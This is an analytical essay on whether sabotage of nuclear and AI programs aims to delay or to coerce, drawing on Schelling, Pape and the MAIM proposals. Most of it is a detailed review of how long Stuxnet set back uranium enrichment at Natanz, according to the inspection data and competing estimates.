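# Sabotage to delay and sabotage to coerce in AI nonproliferation

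## Delay and coercion as two aims of sabotage

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep dangerous weapons and technologies from states and groups that do not yet have them. Governments pursue it mostly through treaties, inspections, export controls and sanctions. Some have also used sabotage, which here means any deliberate damage to another state's program, including by malicious software, planted explosives or air strikes. In the 2020s, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed sabotaging AI projects that a rival state finds too dangerous to tolerate.

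A saboteur can aim to delay a program or to coerce its owners. Delay is how much later the program reaches its goal than it would have without the attack. Coercion uses harm, or the threat of more harm, to make the owners choose differently even though they could still carry on.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel's leaders expected Iraq to use for making nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for military planners, classed the raid as a rare case of force with no coercive purpose, because Israel wanted to cripple the Iraqi program for a time and presumably did not expect to discourage Baghdad from trying again. The raid can also be read as coercive. The physical damage is consistent with either aim, and Israel's government announced the raid and declared that it would not let an enemy develop weapons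 of mass destruction, which any government in the region could take as a warning about its own next reactor.

The two aims require different evidence, though. On Mueller's reading, the raid succeeded if it delayed Iraq's bomb, whatever Saddam Hussein thought about it afterwards. If the raid was a warning, it succeeded only if Iraq, or some other government, gave up something it could still have done. A change of mind would meet that test even if the damage was trivial, but a ten-year delay alone would not. Both judgments depend on what would have happened without the sabotage. To measure delay, one has to estimate when the program would have reached its goal undisturbed. Coercion succeeds, on Mueller's definition, when the target complies and would not have done so without the pressure. If a government stops for its own reasons, the threat was irrelevant, but outsiders may struggle to tell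 the difference even long afterwards.

### Brute force and coercion

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the classic distinction between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state using brute force seizes, holds or disables something by overcoming the enemy's strength, and it need not consider what the enemy wants. Schelling remarked that forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion requires a victim with something to lose. The harm gains the attacker nothing directly and is useful only to the extent that the victim changes course because it expects more. Brute force therefore succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve.

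Schelling's example of jail shows how one practice can have two opposite measures of success. A government that jails people to prevent them from committing crimes succeeds by catching as many offenders as possible, but one that uses jail as a threat succeeds when it has to jail very few. Similarly, destroying more machines is better, up to a point, when the aim of sabotage is delay. When the aim is coercion, a long list of attacks suggests that the earlier ones did not persuade the target.

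The difference between delay and coercion lies, in Schelling's words, "as often in the intent as in the instrument", and he conceded that motives can be mixed. It also depends on whose decision one looks at. German bombers over London in 1940 might have terrorized Londoners into panic, but Churchill was not going to give in over a few casualties. For his government, the raids caused inefficiency by disrupting transport and making people afraid to go to work. Similarly, attacks that frighten engineers into resigning from a weapons program coerce the engineers, but they affect the government by leaving it short of staff and delaying the program.

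Coercion also has requirements that delay does not. The victim must know which behavior brings the harm and which will end it, and must believe that complying will stop the harm, or it has no reason to give in. The two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed, because the victim must find compliance less damaging than the threatened harm. Sabotage meant only to delay a program can succeed without meeting these conditions, so the attacker need not give a warning, make a demand or reveal its identity.

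Coercion takes two forms. Deterrence keeps a target from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling proposed in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, makes a target stop or undo something. The deterring side draws a line or sets a trip-wire and then waits, indefinitely if deterrence works. The compelling side has to move first, and often has to keep up the punishment until the other yields, so it needs a form of punishment it can sustain for that long. It also has to set a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that the target has no reason to. The demand is also harder to state, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear enough.

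Mueller considered compellence generally harder than deterrence, partly because governments tend to persist in policies they have already adopted. But he warned against distinguishing the two too sharply, since a demand to halt an invasion both compels the invader to stop and deters a further advance. Demands on a nuclear program can be similarly ambiguous, for instance when adversaries threaten a state that already enriches uranium to keep it from enriching any further. Soldiers and officials do not always distinguish the terms. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, the drafters of a new version of Joint Publication 1.0, a US military doctrine document, used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.

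### Punishment, and three meanings of denial

In *Bombing to Win*, a study of air campaigns, the political scientist Robert Pape (1996) distinguished two ways to coerce a target, punishment and denial. Punishment makes resisting more painful, typically by hurting civilians or the economy. Denial lowers the target's chance of getting what it is fighting for, so that further resistance looks pointless. Mueller wrote that punishment relies on fear of future pain, while denial relies on hopelessness. He added that denial has a practical advantage, because the damage helps the attacker even if the target refuses to give in.

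In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of the theory, Pape counted 40 cases from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991 and concluded that coercion succeeded mostly through denial, while punishment rarely if ever worked. His clearest example is Vietnam, where American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to make the North end the insurgency in the South. A very similar campaign in 1972 helped bring the North to negotiations, although it killed fewer civilians. Pape argued that the North had by then switched from guerrilla war, which bombing could do little to undermine, to a massive conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops together could stop. Whether damage amounts to denial therefore depends on what the target's plan needs to work. Pape also noted that successful coercion seldom saves much time or money compared with winning the war outright. His cases mostly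 concern armies and territory, so the record may well not carry over to laboratories and data centers.

People outside Pape's tradition use the word "denial" differently, and Samuel Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traced the resulting confusion to two schools of thought. Writers on coercion, who started from the problem of nuclear weapons, care about the effect on the adversary's mind, so they usually want denial to be visible. Naval theorists and their successors care about what the adversary can do, such as use its sea lanes. They consider denial useful even if it changes nobody's mind, and in their tradition it often comes by surprise.

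In writing about sabotage, "denial" has at least three senses. It can mean setting a program back, which amounts to delay. *Beyond deterrence*, a 2023 study, lists "capability elimination" among four logics of denial, but elimination only delays a target that can rebuild. Denial can also mean convincing the target that it will fail. Pape uses the word this way, and it has the same sense in "deterrence by denial", where a state holds back from an action because it expects the action to fail. Finally, denial can mean preventing success for good. *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses the second and third senses. It is an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, on deterring AI projects by threats of sabotage. It explains deterrence by denial as a raised expectation of failure, then concludes that sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than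 deny it.

Sabotage can delay a project without coercing its owners into abandoning it. If they take two years to rebuild a sabotaged plant, the rebuilding may leave them more confident than before. A government might also give up after a series of setbacks that each lasted no more than a few months, because it has concluded that the saboteurs will always come back.

### What makes an action deniable

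US law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) distinguishes covert action, in which planners conceal the sponsor, from clandestine operations, in which they typically conceal the activity itself. An explosion at a factory can therefore be covert even if the public knows it happened.

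In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) distinguish between whether a state's role in an operation is apparent and whether the state acknowledges it. A state can plausibly deny a role that is neither apparent nor acknowledged, which was the standard the US National Security Council set for covert operations in 1948. If the role is apparent but unacknowledged, the denial is implausible. Cormac and Aldrich argue that many operations were of this kind, including the CIA's failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. There are degrees in between because an operation has several audiences. The target's intelligence service may be certain who did it while the target's public, or a third country, is not.

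A deniable action is an operation whose sponsor does not acknowledge it and hopes nobody will prove who was responsible, though the target may well know. Cormac and Aldrich argue that covert operations quite often depend on the target's knowledge for their effect, which they place somewhere between diplomacy and open force. They cite Frank Wisner, the CIA's head of operations, who said of the agency's campaign in Indonesia that it was time to hold President Sukarno's "feet to the fire". A saboteur who does not acknowledge an operation may therefore have wanted more than delay.

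### Uranium enrichment

Much of the evidence about sabotage comes from attacks on Iran's uranium enrichment. Attackers have used explosives, air strikes and malicious software, above all Stuxnet, which damaged machines at the Natanz plant.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 7 atoms in 1,000 are uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises that share. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that drives the heavier molecules outward and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge achieves very little, engineers connect many of them, often more than a hundred, into a cascade, in which each stage passes its slightly richer gas to the next.

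| Share of uranium-235 | What it is for | Uranium atoms in total for every 7 of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | 1,000 |
| 3.5 percent | Fuel for power reactors | 200 |
| 20 percent | Fuel for some research reactors; the threshold of "highly enriched" uranium | 35 |
| 60 percent | Few civilian uses; a short step from weapon grade | 12 |
| 90 percent | Weapon grade | 8 |

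The last column leaves out the uranium-235 that operators lose during enrichment, but it shows why the higher levels alarm other governments. A plant has to remove 965 of the original 1,000 atoms to get from natural uranium to 20 percent, but only 27 more to reach weapon grade. By the usual measure of enrichment effort, reaching 20 percent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

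Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has running, how good they are, and how much partly enriched uranium it has stored. It does not include the time to build the bomb. An attack can double a country's breakout time without delaying any bomb, if the government has not decided to make one.

### AI compute

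AI compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house and power those chips. Developers make the most capable new models through training runs, in which many thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If a run breaks down or someone tampers with it, they can resume from the last sound checkpoint.

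*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium. Both are physical and hard to make, and the quantity of each matters. The paper cites a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that compute matters across models in general, but it doesn't show how much time a single project loses when some of its chips stop working. For the study of sabotage, centrifuges may be a closer comparison, since chips do the processing and the checkpoint is the half-finished product, like partly enriched uranium. The main difference is that a developer can copy a checkpoint, unlike uranium, and keep the copies at several sites.

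### Proposals to limit AI by sabotage

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, brought the idea to a wide public in a 2023 article for *Time*. In his version, sabotage would enforce an agreement. As MIRI recounts, he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that its signatories should be willing to destroy a violator's data center by air strike.

The best-known version, which needs no agreement, is what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that no great power will let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that each will sabotage the other's project before it succeeds. The measures they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers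 and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter governments from making the attempt, but critics, including MIRI, doubt that it is strong enough.

MAIM includes both aims. Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence as a constraint on what rival states intend, whereas they would use export controls and security measures to limit what terrorists can do. Yet the attacks on their escalation ladder would work by disabling projects, and they hope for a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for MIRI, describes a similar world as one of four scenarios. In it, states slow AI development by sabotaging one another's projects or merely threatening to. An observer could tell delay from coercion by the state of the hardware. Delay puts chips out of service or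 forces runs to start again, while under coercion the chips are intact but a government has decided not to use them for the run its rivals fear.

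## How damage to a program becomes lost time

Analysts can sometimes count a program's broken machines, but they have to estimate how much time it lost. Every estimate depends on an assumption about when the program would have reached its goal undisturbed, because nobody can observe that date.

### A formula for constant capacity

Imagine a plant with a fixed number of identical machines, all of them running, and an owner who needs a fixed amount of output. An attack puts a fraction f of the machines out of action for r months, after which they all return. The plant falls behind by f × r months of full production and has to run that much longer at the end:

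delay ≈ f × r

In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection reports that about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz had broken around the end of 2009. Suppose that 1,000 of 9,000 working machines are out for an illustrative six months. Then f, the fraction of machines out of service, is one-ninth, and the delay is two-thirds of a month, or about three weeks.

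If the machines return steadily over the six months rather than all at the end, the delay halves to ten days. If the owner can never replace them, the plant runs at eight-ninths of its old rate for good, and a goal that was 24 months away is now 27. How long r lasts depends on what broke. After a later blackout at Natanz, the physicist David Albright explained in Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that engineers can restore power quickly, but that centrifuges that stop abruptly may shake apart.

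The formula accounts for lost capacity but not lost product. *Preventing Iran from Getting Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2012) put Iran's output of low-enriched uranium at 150 to 170 kilograms a month and its total production by then at about 5.5 tonnes. At that rate, replacing all 5.5 tonnes would have taken about three years, even with every centrifuge intact.

### Where the formula breaks down

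Spare capacity can reduce the delay to nothing. In November 2009, one section of Natanz had 18 cascades, of which only six were enriching uranium. The other 12 were ready and probably spinning, but operators were not feeding them uranium. By the end of January, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades in that section, and six were still enriching. Across the whole plant, the number of enriching cascades fell only from 24 to 23. The damage may still have delayed Iran, because 12 cascades in the same section had been enriching in June 2009, and some of the spare ones may have been idle because of earlier trouble, possibly sabotage. Albright and colleagues also thought the operators might have hurried to replace broken machines in the working cascades. The plant's designers had planned for quick replacement, because about 10 percent of the centrifuges broke in a normal year.

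Damage also causes no delay if the program is waiting for something else. In early 2012 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed more than 8,000 empty centrifuge casings at Natanz and at Fordow, a second enrichment site. The casings were easy to make, but the rotors that spin inside them need maraging steel, a very strong alloy that Iran struggled to buy abroad. Albright and colleagues doubted that Iran had enough of it. Wrecking some of the casings would probably not have delayed the program.

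A shortage makes damage worse if the broken machines contain the scarce material. Early in 2011, Albright and Stricker estimated in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* that Iran could build at most 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of its basic model in total without more raw materials from overseas. It had about 9,000 in place and had already broken about 2,000 others, which left enough material for 1,000 to 4,000 more. If a program needs more machines than its remaining material allows, the delay lasts until it finds a new supply, however few machines the attack destroyed.

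A program that is still growing can lose time without losing any machines. Suppose the owner of 9,000 centrifuges had planned to add 500 a month, and stops adding them for six months while all the existing ones keep running. A goal of 12,000 machines then comes six months late. If the goal is instead an amount of uranium that would have taken two years to produce, the delay is a little over three months, because the existing machines carry on producing during the halt. The length of the halt is therefore an upper limit. (Stocks that multiply quickly, as AI chips do, need a calculation of their own.)

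The formula doesn't apply to the loss of specialists or designs, because that delay depends on how hard they are to replace. Albright and colleagues expected the killing of Iranian scientists to do little to slow a program with thousands of specialists and ingrained know-how. A small team could be more vulnerable. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial control system without writing it down. If only two people hold such knowledge, losing them delays the program until others work it out again, even if the two were a tiny fraction of the staff. Losing a design causes no delay if the engineers kept a copy. Otherwise, the delay lasts as long as it takes them to redo the work.

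Finally, an owner who suspects sabotage may switch off healthy machines while looking for the fault. In mid-November 2010 Iran halted all enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, immediately raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible. During a complete shutdown f equals 1, so a two-week search delays the program by two weeks, the same delay as losing 1,000 of 9,000 machines for 18 weeks. Concealed sabotage may prolong the search, since the engineers also have to consider faulty parts and their own mistakes.

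The table applies these cases to one attack, which breaks 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges.

| Circumstances | Delay |
|---|---|
| The owner has 1,000 spare machines ready to run | None |
| All 9,000 were in use, and the broken ones return after six months | About three weeks |
| The owner cannot replace them, and the goal was two years away | Three months |
| The owner shuts the whole plant for six months to find the fault | Six months |
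| The goal requires more machines than the remaining material can make | Until a new supply arrives, possibly years |

Analysts who agree on the number of broken machines can therefore disagree about the length of the delay by a factor of 50 or more. For Stuxnet, Albright and colleagues estimated a delay of "about a year" and the Belfer Center estimated "fewer than three months," while *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) suggests that Iran may even have benefited.

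### Choosing the path that never happened

The program's own earlier output is the easiest baseline, but it can be badly misleading. Natanz produced more low-enriched uranium per month between November 2009 and February 2010, when the 1,000 centrifuges probably broke, than it had before, so a before-and-after comparison would show no delay. But Albright and colleagues pointed out that production was still far below what the machines were designed for, so Iran may have produced less than it expected. Longer comparisons can also mislead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, noted that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. This shows that the program wasn't stopped, but Iran might have reached the same stockpile earlier without the attacks.

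Measuring delay against the owner's official plan tends to produce the opposite error, overstating the time lost to sabotage. Iran planned to install 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and ten years after construction began it had installed fewer than 20 percent of them. The program was years behind the plan, but sabotage explains only part of that delay. Iran had suspended enrichment work during negotiations with Britain, France and Germany between 2003 and 2006, its centrifuges worked poorly, and sanctions made parts hard to smuggle.

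An analyst can also use the machines' expected output as the baseline. Levi (2011), in *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities*, put the nominal capacity of Iran's basic centrifuge at slightly more than two units of enrichment work a year and its actual performance at about one. Experts disagreed on whether the machines had technical problems or Iran wasn't running them all the time. Measured against nominal capacity, the whole shortfall looks like the result of sabotage, although much of it could have occurred anyway.

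The count of broken machines also needs a baseline, because f should include only failures beyond the normal rate. At a normal failure rate of 10 percent a year, a plant with 9,000 machines loses about 450 in six months without sabotage.

A trend from several years before the attack is usually better than any of these comparisons, but it still requires a guess about whether growth would have continued. For Natanz, that guess greatly affects the estimate. Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges enriching uranium in early 2012, roughly the number it had installed by 2009. An analyst who assumes that installation would have continued at its earlier pace will find a delay of two years or more, and must then divide that delay among sabotage, sanctions and the shortage of steel.

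### Repair, breakout and a usable weapon

Estimates also differ because they measure the time to reach different endpoints, and repairing a plant can take much longer than restoring its output. In late August 2010, seven months after the inspectors found the 11 disconnected cascades, six cascades in that section of Natanz were still out of use, but the plant's output held steady at its new, higher level. Iran was using more raw uranium per kilogram of product, however, which may mean that the centrifuges were working less efficiently.

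Levi calculated Iran's breakout time, the time needed just to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, for the 4,804 centrifuges enriching at Natanz in November 2010. If Iran rearranged them for this purpose, it would need about ten months starting from natural uranium, but only two or three months starting from the low-enriched uranium it already had. With several hundred kilograms of 20 percent uranium, far more than it then had, the same centrifuges would need a month or less. Breakout time can therefore shrink after a successful attack, because the stockpile keeps growing while the owner makes repairs. It might have shrunk further without the attack, and only that difference is due to the sabotage.

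Breakout estimates for the same program at the same time can differ by a factor of two. In early 2011, the US government estimated that Iran would need about one year. Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, thought six months was possible if Iran prepared in advance and ran its centrifuges somewhat better.

A usable weapon takes longer still. In 2012 Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran needed about four months to make the uranium for one bomb, about a year to build a crude device, and longer for a warhead that would fit on a missile. If the weapon builders must wait for the uranium, each extra month of enrichment delays the weapon by a month. But if they can work in parallel and need a year for their part, an attack that lengthens enrichment from four months to eight doubles the breakout time without delaying the weapon.

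Iran may have had no planned date for sabotage to postpone. According to Albright and Stricker, most international analysts believed in early 2011 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

### Who publishes estimates, and why

Most people who publish such figures have a stake in the result. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, reportedly said that a series of malfunctions had delayed Iran's program and that it could not produce a bomb before 2015. A long delay weakens the case for an air strike, and it reflects well on an intelligence service if people believe the service caused the malfunctions. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu responded that opinions in Israel's security establishment differed, and Dagan then conceded that some scenarios could shorten the time. A government that wants to keep pressure on Iran has reason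 to prefer an early date.

The target usually has reason to understate the damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that his experts had found the virus before it did harm. Albright and colleagues replied that if Stuxnet did attack Natanz, the IAEA's data implied far more serious damage. A target can also exaggerate its strength. In 2012, Albright and colleagues wondered whether the 8,000 empty casings were a bluff.

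Outside experts have no secrets to protect, but they often recommend policies. Albright and Stricker presented Iran's setbacks as a reason to give diplomacy more time, and the 2012 study recommended more covert action to slow the program. The Belfer Center brief used its low figure to argue that cyberattacks on physical infrastructure cost the attacker more than the defender. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and it is better to start with their assumptions about spare machines or expected output, which are much easier to check than their motives.

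### A checklist for claims of a setback

When someone claims that an attack "set a program back" by some period, these questions help to establish what the claim means and how far to trust it:

1. Which goal does the period refer to: a repaired plant, enough material for one bomb, a crude device, or a weapon the military could use?
2. Where does the undisturbed path come from? Earlier output tends to hide delay in a growing program, while official plans and design capacity tend to inflate it.
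3. How many of the damaged machines were actually working, and how many would have broken anyway?
4. What was the program waiting for when the attack came? If it was waiting for steel or a warhead design, lost machines may not matter.
5. Did the attack destroy stored product, or only the means of making more?
6. Does the period include a shutdown or a halt in expansion, and would the owner have stopped for some other reason?
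7. What else slowed the program at the time, and how did the analyst separate it from the sabotage?
8. How soon after the attack did the analyst make the estimate? An early figure has to guess how fast the owner will recover and may miss faults that appear later.
9. Who gains if people believe the figure, and has anyone with the opposite interest arrived at a similar one?

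## How long Stuxnet delayed enrichment at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz by changing the speed at which they spun. It also switched off the alarms that would have alerted operators. No government claimed it, but *The New York Times* reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together, in a campaign that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama.

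The best-known version of Stuxnet probably reached Natanz in 2009, and outside researchers discovered it in 2010. An older version, which interfered with the flow of gas, was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up the plant's first large section. It attacked only six of the section's 18 cascades. According to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013), this could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. If the older version worked, sabotage was already reducing the plant's output in 2008 and early 2009, the years most analysts use as their baseline.

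### Whether Stuxnet broke the centrifuges

Most estimates of the delay start from the roughly 1,000 centrifuges that broke around the end of 2009, all IR-1s, Iran's basic model. Inspectors did not count broken machines, so Albright and colleagues inferred the breakage because Iran had replaced about that many. The 11 cascades that Iran disconnected held 1,804 centrifuges.

The evidence that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges is circumstantial but fairly strong. The normal operating speed written into the code almost exactly matched the IR-1's, and the highest speed it commanded was close to the limit of what the IR-1's rotor can withstand. The timing also fits. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which would be a few months before the breakage.

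However, ISIS could not confirm that Natanz used the electrical equipment that Stuxnet targeted, and the IAEA did not know what equipment the plant had. The damage occurred mainly in the second section that Iran built, whose centrifuges may simply have been badly made, although that would not explain why they took so long to fail. Albright and Walrond (2010) discussed the disconnected cascades in *Supplement to Iran’s Gas Centrifuge Program* in March 2010, before anyone outside had identified Stuxnet. They suspected serious technical problems, but also thought Iran might be moving centrifuges to another site or giving priority to the new plant at Fordow.

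By the end of 2010, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, considered it beyond reasonable doubt that Stuxnet was meant to delay Iranian enrichment by breaking centrifuges. He was more cautious about whether it had succeeded. His *To kill a centrifuge*, published in 2013, points out that outsiders did not know how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had a different cause.

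Stuxnet is still the most likely explanation for the loss of the 1,000 centrifuges. It is a much weaker explanation for the other problems at Natanz in those years, but the longer estimates of delay tend to depend on attributing those problems to it too.

### Estimates from zero to five years

The first estimates put the delay at three to five years, according to the Cato Institute. In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported that internal Obama administration estimates put it at 18 months to two years. The administration did not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure is for the delay to enrichment or to a bomb, or whether it excludes delays caused by sanctions.

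Israeli and American statements from January 2011 are even harder to use to estimate the delay. Meir Dagan forecast that Iran would have no bomb before 2015, but calculating a delay from that date would require his earlier forecast. The Washington Times (2011) reported that both countries had recently revised their estimates because Iran was having difficulty building large numbers of centrifuges. The US analysis it described emphasized Iran's trouble acquiring the equipment to make centrifuges and run them properly, which could have resulted from export controls as much as from malware. The two governments also started from different timetables for an Iranian weapon, as Dagan acknowledged in a 2007 meeting described in a leaked US cable.

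ISIS worked from the inspection reports, so outsiders can check its reasoning. In its first assessment, in December 2010, it said only that Stuxnet might have set Iran back for a time. In a February 2011 follow-up, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it concluded more definitely that the attack had delayed the plant's expected expansion and used up part of a limited supply of replacement centrifuges, but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. By 2012 Albright and colleagues had put the delay at about a year. In the same study, they wrote that Iran would probably have had nuclear weapons by then without past negotiated outcomes, international pressure, sanctions and intelligence operations. This far larger claim concerns the combined effect of all these measures over many years.

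| Source | Delay | What the estimate refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimates, according to the Cato Institute | Three to five years | The nuclear program |
| US officials, in *The New York Times* | 18 months to two years | The nuclear program |
| Albright and colleagues | About a year | The centrifuge program |
| Belfer Center | Fewer than three months | The nuclear program |
| Barzashka | None, and possibly a gain for Iran | Enrichment and the potential to make weapons |

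### The inspectors' figures

The IAEA reported on Natanz about four times a year. Its inspectors counted how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many of those were enriching, meaning that Iran was feeding them uranium gas. The IAEA (2009) found 3,936 centrifuges enriching on 1 February 2009 and 4,920 at the end of May. The number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in early November, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), but by then only 3,936 of them were enriching.

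The table follows the plant through the attack. The third column gives the average production of low-enriched uranium, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The last column gives the average enrichment work per centrifuge in each reporting period, as calculated by Albright and Walrond (2011) in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*. They thought Iran was probably aiming for about 1.0.

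| Date | Centrifuges enriching | Centrifuges installed | Low-enriched uranium (kg a month) | Work per enriching machine (units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | 3,936 | 5,537 | 69 | 0.52 |
| May 2009 | 4,920 | 7,221 | 83 | 0.49 |
| August 2009 | 4,592 | 7,200 to 8,700 | 85 | 0.54 |
| November 2009 | 3,936 | 8,692 | 85 | 0.64 |
| January 2010 | 3,772 | 6,724, plus 1,804 disconnected | 117 | 0.92 |
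| May 2010 | 3,936 | 8,528 | 125 | 0.90 |
| August 2010 | about 3,800 | 8,000 to 9,000 | 125 | 0.92 |
| November 2010 | 4,804 | about 8,000 | 125 | 0.78 |
| February 2011 | about 5,100 | about 8,000 | 150 | 0.81 |
| May 2011 | about 5,800 | about 8,000 | 150 | 0.80 |
| August 2011 | about 6,000 | about 8,000 | 150 | 0.74 |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The production figures for 2009 come from Iran's own running estimates, beginning with the 171 kilograms it reported for mid-November 2008 to the end of January 2009, which Daily Alert's *IAEA Report* reproduces. The figure of 125 is an average for February to mid-October 2010 and rests mainly on the 3,135 kilograms that the IAEA (2011) verified as the plant's total production up to that October. The figure of 150 is an average for the year to August 2011. In the later rows, the count of enriching machines is an upper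 limit because some centrifuges in the working cascades might not have been enriching, as the IAEA noted in 2011.

Some writers say that Stuxnet destroyed 11 percent of the plant's centrifuges and others say a fifth, because some count all the machines installed and others only those enriching. A cascade at Natanz held 164 machines, so six cascades, the loss that ISIS had in mind, make 984. That is 11 percent of the 8,692 machines installed in November 2009 and exactly a fifth of the 4,920 that were enriching at the end of May that year. *The New York Times* similarly reported that the attackers had temporarily disabled almost 1,000 of 5,000 spinning centrifuges.

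Writers have been unclear about what each fraction measures. The Christian Science Monitor described the loss as more than a tenth of the plant's capacity, although more than half of the installed machines were producing nothing. The Cato Institute called it a fifth of the total at Natanz, but it was a fifth of the machines in use. The loss was also about a quarter of the 3,936 machines that were enriching in November, just before most of the breakage.

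None of these fractions measures how much output Iran lost then, because the plant had only one fewer cascade enriching at the end of January than in November. The number of centrifuges enriching had already fallen further, from 4,920 to 3,936, between June and November 2009. The estimate depends more on whether Stuxnet also caused that earlier fall than on exactly how many machines broke.

### The skeptics' case

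In a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article, Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, made the fullest case that Stuxnet did not delay enrichment for long. She reviewed the public record and found many claims that Stuxnet had crippled Natanz but little verifiable evidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* The inspectors' data showed more uranium coming out of the plant after the attack than before it and, in time, more centrifuges running.

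She also argued that the attack helped Iran by exposing weaknesses at Natanz that the Iranians would otherwise have missed, and by giving other governments a false sense that they had more time. Datamation quotes her conclusion that Iran increased its weapons potential "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". Apart from the question of damage, she objected to the attack's timing, according to Firstpost. If Iran had begun making weapon-grade uranium, a cyberattack could have given other governments valuable time to respond by other means. But Iran was not about to do so in 2009 and 2010, so the attackers revealed their method for a delay that nobody urgently needed.

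Other scholars reached less sweeping conclusions. The Cato Institute quotes Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who published a study of Stuxnet in 2013, as saying that the worm at best slowed enrichment temporarily. It also quotes Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who wrote in *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* that it was unclear whether Stuxnet had significantly affected Iran. A Western diplomat with access to confidential IAEA reports said in early 2011 that the Iranians had replaced broken machines quickly and were working hard to keep output stable, according to a Ynet report citing *The Washington Post*.

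The data support the skeptics on production. Total output rose by more than a third, from about 85 kilograms a month to 117, so the centrifuges that kept enriching after the attack must have been doing more work. In March 2010, Albright and Walrond had expected such improvement as Iran gained experience in running cascades. In 2011 they suggested that the centrifuges still enriching may have been the better ones, most of them in the plant's first section. Losing the worse machines would raise the average work per machine but could not explain the rise in total output.

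That improvement also weakens the skeptics' case. If Iran was learning to get almost twice as much from each machine, then without the attacks it could have done so with 4,900 machines rather than 3,800, and production would have risen further than it did. The Cato Institute reads the rise as a sign that the attacks spurred Iran to produce more, which is possible, but ordinary learning explains it just as well. Cato also states that Iran increased its number of operating centrifuges during the attack. The number was higher in November 2010 than in February 2009, but in between it fell by almost a quarter from its peak.

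In her abstract, Barzashka calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive", which seems right. But inconclusive evidence of damage does not establish that there was none, and her claim that Iran benefited overall needs separate evidence. Iran probably improved its security after the attack, but the inspection figures cannot show how much this helped, or whether later sabotage would have worked better without the improvements. *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013) reports that intelligence agencies objected that Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production, but it mentions no data to support them.

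### Slow attrition and its cost

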